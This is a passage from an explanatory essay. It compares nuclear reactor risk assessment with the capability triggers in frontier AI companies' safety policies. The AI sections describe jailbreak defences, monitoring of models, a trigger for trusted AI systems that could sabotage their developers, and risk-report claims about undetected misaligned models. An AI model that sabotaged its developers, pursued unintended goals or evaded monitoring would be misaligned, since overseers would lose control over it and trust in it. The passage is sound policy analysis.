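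The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program extends the evidence to near misses. A precursor is an event that takes a plant part of the way to core damage. Analysts take what went wrong as given and use a PRA to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

In the earlier example of a leak and two pumps, suppose workers discover that pump A has been broken for six months. A leak happens once in 1,000 years and pump B fails once in 100 attempts, so the probability of core damage during those six months was:

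0.5 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

This assumes that pump B's condition was independent of pump A's. If a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause, finding A broken raises the chance that B was also broken from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. The answer then becomes about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵.

The programme's first report, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) says its analysts screened 19,400 reports from plant owners, reviewed 529 events in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they considered significant. Three Mile Island ranked highest, with a core-damage probability of 100 per cent, followed by the Browns Ferry fire. With 169 precursors, analysts can see which safeguards keep failing across a fleet, which they could hardly learn from one meltdown in a decade.

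But analysts still have to estimate what the surviving safeguards would have done, and their estimates differed widely. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, compared the NRC's estimates with the industry's. For the ten most serious events in the 1982 report, the industry's estimates averaged 11.8 per cent of the NRC's. For the Browns Ferry fire, the industry's estimate was less than 1 per cent of the NRC's. For ten serious violations since 2000, the average was 12.7 per cent. Lochbaum concludes that the gap had hardly narrowed in decades.

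Judging by Lochbaum's figures, however, the typical gap shrank from a factor of about 50 to a factor of about 8. The early average understates the early gap because it includes Three Mile Island, where both sides gave a probability of 100 per cent because the core had already melted. The other nine industry estimates average only about 2 per cent of the NRC's. The newer comparison may exaggerate the disagreement, because it includes only violations that the NRC had rated as serious. Even so, a factor of 8 is large for two groups analysing the same event at the same plant, and the owners, who benefit from a low number, always produced the lower one.

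### Shared causes and Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan was the most serious case of a shared cause of failure being stronger than expected.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake shook the plant. The three running reactors shut down, and emergency generators powered their cooling. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which was designed for less than 6 metres. It flooded the generators and electrical equipment, and the cores of all three reactors melted over the following days.

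Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, points out that the plant had 13 backup generators and the tsunami disabled all but one. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing 12 together would be about 10⁻¹¹. A competent analyst would not assume the failures were unrelated, but analyzing the generators more carefully would not have helped much either. If a wave high enough to flood them all comes once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose its generators at least once in 1,000 years on average, however many it has and however reliable they are. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how often large tsunamis occur, which nobody can learn by testing generators.

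PRA practitioners can fairly reply that station blackout was already a familiar danger, and that the NRC's later study of five plants examined earthquakes. An analyst who asked what would happen if water reached the generators could have found the weakness without knowing how often a tsunami would reach them. This supports using PRA to rank risks and find weaknesses, but not relying on its estimates of total risk, since Siu and colleagues acknowledge that methods for tsunamis and some other external hazards are less mature than those for failures inside the plant.

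Fukushima also exposed a gap in the NRC's limit on large early releases, which does not count releases that come after an evacuation. Siu and colleagues report that evacuation at Fukushima began after 6 hours and the first release came after about 15 hours, so they count Chernobyl as the only large early release on record. Fukushima nevertheless released about a ninth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl and about an eighth as much caesium, which can contaminate land for decades. A plant could therefore comply with the limit and still have an accident like Fukushima's.

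### Human error, violations and ageing

The importance of human error was one of WASH-1400's most useful findings, but human error has remained one of the hardest things to quantify. Researchers have developed "dynamic" assessments that model how operators and equipment affect each other as an accident unfolds. These might represent the confusion at Three Mile Island better than a tree of successes and failures. No regulatory decision had used a dynamic assessment when Siu and colleagues wrote.

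The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that risk studies describe an idealised plant. The studies assume that owners follow the safety rules, although owners report more than a thousand violations a year. They also assume that designs contain no mistakes, that ageing does no damage and that reactor vessels cannot fail. The group's count does not show how many violations were dangerous, and many may have had no effect on risk. But Siu and colleagues partly concede the point about ageing. They list ageing and sabotage among the subjects that published uncertainty ranges usually leave out. The 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse left out slow corrosion.

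### Designs that stay the same for decades

Failure records are useful only while the equipment and its surroundings stay similar. Nuclear plants are well suited to such records because an owner may run the same reactor for 40 years or more, replacing parts with similar ones, so what engineers learn in the first decade still applies in the third. Wear and corrosion make the old record less reliable, but usually slowly enough to leave time for inspections.

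Two plants with similar designs can still have quite different risks. Repeated assessments found that the most important accidents depended on details of each plant, such as where its cables ran. A good assessment of one reactor is therefore of limited use for a similar one, as the Lewis group had warned.

A new design loses some of the benefit of experience, even if it is safer. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) discusses the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor whose emergency cooling relies on gravity and natural air flow rather than powered pumps. If normal cooling fails, valves release water from a tank in the roof onto the steel containment vessel. The water carries heat away as it evaporates, and rising warm air draws cooler air in through openings in the outer building. The tank holds enough water for about 72 hours.

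A pump losing power cannot make the system fail, as happened at Fukushima. But decades of records on powered pumps are little help in predicting how well it will work. Designers may have good physical reasons to expect an improvement long before they have enough data to measure it. Arnold Gundersen, a former industry executive, argued that the openings could make a radioactive leak more likely and more serious.

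### Review, standards and a public limit

The NRC published its next major study, NUREG-1150, in final form in 1990, after drafts and outside criticism. It assessed five plants, including the two from WASH-1400, using more than 15 years of additional research and operating data. Bartel says its results were similar to WASH-1400's but indicated that the plants were safer.

NUREG-1150 also handled disagreement more openly than Rasmussen's team had. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute had produced different estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur. The study gave separate results for each, so readers could see how much the results depended on which estimate was used. Rasmussen's team had merged two very different bounds for control-rod failures into a single answer.

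In 2004 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200, which explains how an owner can show that a PRA is good enough for a particular decision. Under the guide, reviewers who did not build the PRA compare it with a published industry standard, and the owner must resolve any shortcomings they find or show that those shortcomings do not affect the decision. This makes it harder for an owner to leave out fires or use an unexplained failure rate.

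Standards mostly control how analysts work, and competent work can still produce a wrong total. They also leave some uncertainty unmeasured. According to Siu and colleagues, the standard in use when they wrote required analysts to describe their uncertainties but not to quantify them. Most of the estimates that plant owners sent to the NRC had no numerical range.

When the estimate is a range, someone also has to decide which value to compare with the limit. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose CDF has a 5 per cent chance of being below 10⁻⁶ and a 5 per cent chance of being above 10⁻⁴. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the median is 10⁻⁵ but the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, because the small chance of a much higher CDF raises the mean. The NRC uses the mean, which gives owners some incentive to reduce their uncertainty.

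The 1986 safety goals set a public limit on acceptable risk. They did not make risk estimates more accurate, but without them, the company that calculated a risk could also have decided whether it was low enough.

### What WASH-1400 lacked when it was already useful

The 1975 study had little data on human error, treated fires and earthquakes weakly, and was inadequately reviewed. There was also no quality standard for it to meet and no official limit to compare its total risk estimate with. It still led engineers to a valve problem that they could fix.

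Most of the conditions above are therefore not necessary for ranking weaknesses. The study did have a detailed description of two real plants, failure records for many of their parts, and analysts who understood how one system affected another. It also helped that engineers could check a suspected weakness directly. An engineer can examine a valve that a PRA has flagged rather than trust the PRA, but nobody can check a total CDF by inspection.

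### Predicted and observed accidents

Counting accidents is the obvious way to check the totals. Raju lists eight commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima. The world had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, so the observed frequency was 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

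The total has grown since then without adding to the list of accidents. IAEA (2025), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts it at about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024. The result depends on what counts as one accident:

| What is counted | Number | Frequency per reactor-year | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor on Raju's list | 8 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
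| The same list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, once each | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The intervals assume that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. The first interval is too narrow because a single tsunami caused three of the eight accidents. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts only two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It counts serious releases rather than damaged cores, so its total is not comparable with a CDF.

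For 61 American reactors, Siu and colleagues found estimates of core-damage frequency between about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with an average of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If that average applied to every reactor in the world, about one core-damage accident would have been expected in 20,200 reactor-years. The chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent, and the chance of six or more about one in 1,600. On Raju's count, the world's reactors have almost certainly been more dangerous than the average American estimate, but the accidents on the shortest list could be due to bad luck.

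The record of American reactors alone conflicts less with the estimate. Siu and colleagues count one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 17 per cent, so Three Mile Island does not refute the estimate. It does not confirm the estimate either, because a rate ten times higher would produce at most one accident about 43 per cent of the time.

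Raju's main target is the much lower figures that manufacturers give for new designs, such as 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the AP1000 and 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the French EPR. Raju starts by treating every possible accident rate λ as equally likely. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, Bayes' theorem gives each rate a new probability density:

*P*(λ | *n*) = *T* (λ*T*)ⁿ e^(−λ*T*) / *n*!

Even if Fukushima is counted as one accident, the probability that the true rate is 10⁻⁷ or lower is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju finds that this conclusion holds even assuming large differences between regions and improvements over time.

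The calculation shows that past reactors melted down more often than once in ten million years. Manufacturers of new reactors can accept this, because the accident at Chernobyl does not rule out that an AP1000 is far safer. But the record shows how much safer the new design would have to be to reach that rate, and operating experience cannot yet confirm that it is.

### How much experience a limit requires

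Suppose a regulator wanted to support a CDF of 10⁻⁴ a year, the working figure behind the NRC's cancer goal, from operating experience alone. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in *T* reactor-years is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴, the regulator needs a record so long that a reactor fleet with that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding an accident:

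e^(−0.0001 × *T*) = 0.05

*T* = 3.0 / 0.0001 ≈ 30,000 reactor-years

A fleet of 100 reactors would need to run for about 300 years without an accident, or about 30,000 reactor-years. A single accident during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. The world's 20,200 reactor-years of operation would be too few even if no core had ever melted. Supporting the AP1000's figure in the same way would take about six million reactor-years.

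Regulators need not wait 300 years, because they have other evidence, including component tests and knowledge of physics. Someone who already has good reason to expect a low accident rate needs less operating experience to be confident of it. But most of that confidence then comes from the model rather than from the absence of accidents, so the model has to be trustworthy.

### The case against absolute estimates

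Downer and Ramana argue that a model cannot provide this confidence. They accept that all engineering involves judgement and that most of it works anyway. People can trust a car's reliability because manufacturers have records of many similar cars. Regulators need to know how reliable a reactor is before it runs, and it will never run long enough to confirm the answer. Engineers must work out its reliability from tests of parts, theories of how the parts interact, and forecasts of earthquakes, floods and human behaviour over decades.

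A small error in any of these may be harmless if the claim is modest, but a claim of one accident in two million years requires almost every important assumption to be right. Downer and Ramana illustrate this with an expert who is 99.9999999 per cent certain that a reactor will not fail, but only 80 per cent certain that this number is correct, which makes the number nearly meaningless.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly such doubts take over. Suppose a PRA gives 10⁻⁷ a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it omits something that makes the true rate 10⁻⁴. The overall estimate is then:

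(0.99 × 10⁻⁷) + (0.01 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

That is 11 times the original figure, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the PRA is wrong. Making the rest of the PRA more precise would barely change the estimate. If the PRA figure had been 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same doubt would have raised the estimate by only about 1 per cent. The objection is therefore much stronger against the figures for new designs than against those for existing American plants.

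Downer and Ramana add that engineers use the same knowledge to design a reactor and to predict its failures. An engineer who misunderstands how a pipe corrodes may both build a weak pipe and rate it as safe, whereas a meteorologist's ignorance does not make rain more likely. They also object to two uses of the estimates. American emergency plans prepare more for smaller leaks than for the worst accidents, and economists often leave the worst ones out when they calculate the cost of nuclear power. Neither practice is justified if the probabilities are not well established.

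Raju also takes suppliers' resistance to liability in India as a sign that they do not believe the estimates. If an accident would cost $200 billion and had a probability of 10⁻⁷ a year, its expected cost would be only $20,000 a year per reactor, so suppliers should not mind being liable for it. But a company might also refuse a very small chance of a loss large enough to bankrupt it, so this is weaker evidence than the accident record.

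### The practitioners' replies

Siu and colleagues wrote partly in response to critics who said, after Fukushima, that accidents were more frequent than PRAs implied and that no PRA had predicted the Fukushima accident. George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner and risk assessment specialist, thought both criticisms rested on misunderstandings and started the project in 2013.

Their main reply is that world accident counts lump all reactors together. Chernobyl had a different design from any American plant, and plants everywhere made changes after Three Mile Island, so an average over all of them is a poor estimate for one reactor in Ohio today. This is correct, and a good reason not to use 4 × 10⁻⁴ as the CDF of a particular plant. But if plants differ too much for accidents elsewhere to count against a PRA, practitioners can hardly cite safe years elsewhere in its favour.

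They also say that PRAs do not make predictions. They compare a PRA to a gambler's knowledge that seven is the most likely total of two dice, which a throw of twelve would not disprove. The comparison is too favorable to PRA, because the gambler knows that the dice are fair and can throw them a thousand times. However, Siu and colleagues recommend studying each accident to see whether current methods would have covered it, and they accept that a large gap between predicted and observed frequencies should make analysts re-examine their models.

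The two sides disagree less about uncertainty than they seem to. Siu and colleagues say that the range for a plant's CDF typically spans a factor of ten or more, and that published ranges mostly reflect uncertain inputs such as failure rates. These ranges usually leave out errors in the model and scenarios that nobody thought of. Downer and Ramana consider these omissions decisive. The NRC considers them tolerable because a PRA is never the only basis for a decision, and because a regulator who refuses to use an imperfect estimate must still decide whether the plant can run.

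### Submarines certified without probabilities

The US Navy took a different approach to one part of submarine safety. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably failed and let in seawater. The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme the same year to make sure that a submarine's hull keeps water out and that its crew can recover from flooding.

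SUBSAFE does not accept a PRA as grounds for certification. It requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts about the submarine that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. For a welded pipe, this could include records of the material, the welder's qualifications and the inspection of the finished weld. An estimate that the pipe will fail once in a million years does not qualify, because nobody can verify it. If a record is missing, the Navy treats the work as uncertified until someone repeats the inspection or replaces the part.

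Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Other improvements in design and training probably contributed too, but the SUBSAFE programme's record shows that an organisation can control a rare and catastrophic danger without calculating its probability.

SUBSAFE has advantages that a reactor regulator lacks. It covers a narrow set of known failures, in which seawater gets in or the submarine cannot surface. The Navy also owns the vessels and can keep one in port. A reactor can melt down through thousands of sequences of events, and inspecting every weld does not show which sequences deserve the most attention. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) counts submarines among five fields that combine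 firm requirements for unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks. SUBSAFE keeps its requirements separate from the probabilistic assessment, so a low estimated probability of failure cannot excuse a missing inspection record.

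## Capability triggers in frontier AI safety policies

A capability trigger ties safeguards to what an AI model can do. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. To write a usable trigger, a developer has to settle six things:

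1. the harm it fears
2. the capability it takes as a sign of that harm
3. the evaluation that detects the capability
4. the margin it leaves for error
5. the safeguards it will then apply
6. who decides whether a model has reached the trigger

### A biological-weapons trigger, part by part

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because of a trigger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, known as CBRN-3. The main worry was that someone with no specialist training might use a model to make a biological weapon that could kill a great many people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) argued that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. The trigger did not include an estimate of how many people would try.

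The capability was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use these weapons. This describes uplift, so whether a model has the capability depends on what the same people could do without it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of them would succeed unaided and 3 in 1,000 would succeed with the model's help. The model would triple their chances, but 997 in 1,000 would still fail, and it is unclear whether that counts as helping "significantly". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar trigger but at least specifies the baseline, which is the tools available in 2021.

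Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they test models on parts of the process. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from forming the idea and acquiring materials to releasing the agent, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it uses the best supporting software available. It still treats each result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

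Under version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic decided whether a model needed full tests by first checking whether it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. That meant either a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently the developer uses it, or six months' worth of improvements made after the main training.

Anthropic's first policy called for a margin for error of a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and a dangerous one. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its public record of policy changes that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement to show that a model was far enough below the trigger. If it could not show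 this, it would act as though the model had reached the trigger.

Anthropic applied that rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

The rule favours caution, which is sensible when a false alarm adds cost and frustrates some biologists, while a missed danger could lead to an epidemic. But it also makes the activation weak evidence of what the model can do. Outsiders learned only that Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon.

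The ASL-3 safeguards consist of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard requires protection against persistent attempts at misuse. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection: controls on who gets access, automated filters on questions and answers, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a rapid response to new *jailbreaks* (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The security standard requires strong protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) by criminals and other non-state attackers.

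Version 2.2, which took effect that month, narrowed the security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard shortly before having to meet it.

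Anthropic and OpenAI make the final decisions under their own safety policies, and neither policy gives a regulator a vote. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

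### How the three companies word their triggers

OpenAI and Anthropic currently have fairly similar biological triggers, with a lower level for models that help people with basic training make known weapons and a higher level for new weapons. OpenAI's higher level, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's higher level covers a model that could replace the specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred, for weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. This harm threshold is stricter than the one Anthropic had in February 2026, which was damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

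The cyber triggers differ much more. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the companies' wording side by side:

| Policy | What the cyber trigger describes | What the developer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, High | A model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful security flaws | What the model can do |
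| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm the model would add |
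| Anthropic, version 3 | None | Nothing |

Anthropic's version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as a capability to keep under assessment, without a trigger. Version 3 dropped the entry.

OpenAI can apply its trigger by testing a model. Google DeepMind's also depends on the world outside the laboratory. Anterola and colleagues calculate the additional harm from a model by adding up, over each type of attack *j*:

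Δ*H* = Σ (*N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ with AI − *N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ without AI)

*N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm per success. Suppose criminals attack hospital computers 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises by $125 million, to $225 million a year.

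Suppose the developer offers the model only to vetted security companies, and this prevents nine tenths of the additional harm. The model then adds $12.5 million in harm, although its abilities are the same. OpenAI's trigger would have the same result in both cases, but Google DeepMind's might not. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's trigger.

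Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold but is not yet one, because it does not quantify "severe scale" and a company can judge that expected harm is severe without calculating it. OpenAI considers likelihood at other stages. It chooses triggers that it believes mark a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI also assesses how likely such harm is with the proposed safeguards in place. It requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not define "sufficiently" numerically.

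### OpenAI's Critical trigger in use

OpenAI had taken precautions at the High level before it faced a hard case under its cyber trigger. Between August and November 2025, its models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27 to 76 per cent. In December the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

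On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. In this case, OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet them, while other work continued.

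OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes a wider slowdown, also in response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity being monitored. It also said that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and that it would revise the framework.

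On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical, the first to do so. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

The trigger plainly affected what OpenAI did and placed some burden on the company. But OpenAI defined its stronger requirements, and decided to release the model under them, within four weeks of its first warning. A reader of the framework in 2025 would have known that a Critical model needed more protection, but not how much.

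### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic's older policies were *if-then commitments*. If a model reached a trigger, Anthropic would either have the required safeguards in place or not train or deploy the model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept the triggers but split the "then" into what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it thinks every developer would have to do to keep the risk low. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

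| Trigger in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed for new weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against most state attackers |
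| Widely trusted AI systems that could sabotage their developer or user | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| Automating or greatly speeding up research, starting with AI research | Ambitious security projects, full logs of AI development, and better tests of models and safeguards | Strong arguments covering users, insiders and the models themselves |

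Anthropic has kept its old commitment on known biological weapons almost unchanged. For the more dangerous capabilities, it promises less than it says the world needs. It writes of its own recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make strong arguments for safety, and it has not matched their precautions. It makes no such promise if a close competitor is careless. Since April, its policy has stated explicitly that it may pause in other cases. On 30 November, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as reported by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to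 improve safety*.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report a second reason: the old policy gave the company an incentive not to find that a model had reached a trigger, because the finding could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

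#### Why the triggers were ambiguous

Anthropic had also found it hard to tell whether a model had reached a trigger. Version 2.2 of its policy included a trigger for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, to rely less on that determination.

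The replacement trigger was ambiguous too. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. These differ because twice the research effort may not bring twice the progress. Version 3.1 specified the second meaning. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the trigger requires roughly 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year.

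Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, AI tools that greatly speed up research do not meet the trigger if other sources of progress decline enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic conceded that the trigger "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's Critical trigger for the same danger can require a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months, so the same rate of progress could meet one company's trigger but not the other's.

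On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the trigger. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the trigger, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to private data, had already found it plausible that models from mid-July had met the trigger, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

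Including expectations in a trigger makes sense when waiting for proof would mean acting too late. But the trigger then becomes a forecast, which outsiders can check only if they see the evidence. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it, and that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding.

### What a risk report has to argue

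Version 3 relies on *risk reports*, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Under the old policy, the company asked whether a model had reached a trigger and whether the matching safeguards were in place. A risk report has to go further and argue how much danger is left. Under version 3.4 it must:

- describe each way a catastrophe might happen, the evidence about what the models can do, and the safeguards in place
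- assess the risk that remains after those safeguards, for each danger and overall
- say whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any of its triggers
- explain whether the benefits justify the risk

Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Outside review is required either if the Trust asks for it or if the report covers a model that has reached the automated-research trigger and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

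A risk report resembles a risk assessment more than a trigger does, but it does not have to contain a probability. Anthropic introduced risk reports as documents that "quantify risk". In its August *Risk Report* (2026), however, the argument about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) rests on eight main claims stated in words rather than numbers. For example, expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Like "credible" in the early reactor rules, these words can cover very different probabilities.

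In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for structured safety documents before certain frontier training runs continue. OpenAI hopes these documents will grow into *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

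### Critics and defenders of version 3

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new policy contains no real commitments. In thezvi's view, the old safety levels were valuable because they forced Anthropic either to take an expensive step it had agreed to in advance or to admit that it had not. Under the new policy, thezvi says, Anthropic has to make a strong argument but also judges whether the argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. thezvi also objects that nothing in the policy automatically blocks a release, and that a report every three to six months is slow when new models arrive every two months.

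Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy negatively but became more favourable. They accept that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they doubt it would have kept that promise. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. They think it is better to be open about this than to keep a commitment the company would not honour. They also value the reports because these also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

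Williams and Freund share some of the critics' worries. Anthropic still sets its own goals, measures its own progress and chooses what to leave out. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

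The two sides mostly agree about what the policy contains but disagree about how valuable the old one was. The activation of ASL-3 supports the critics, because Anthropic took a burdensome step to follow a rule it had written earlier, even though it could not then show that the step was necessary. Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4, so nobody could have said exactly what it was promising to do, which supports the defenders.

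Version 3 includes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals that Anthropic can change. One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was more specific than "ASL-4" was, but missing it would not have stopped a release.

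### What the law requires

Company policies were voluntary at first. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, developers agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the developers reduced them. Legislators have since made parts of these commitments compulsory but still let companies decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs the code must model how each harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity, but the estimate can be a number, a position on a grid or a word such as "moderate". The company also writes its own acceptance criteria, normally tiers defined by a model's capabilities,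 with a safety margin. It may add risk estimates to these criteria.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), both laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under SB 53, a framework has to explain the thresholds a developer uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses those thresholds.

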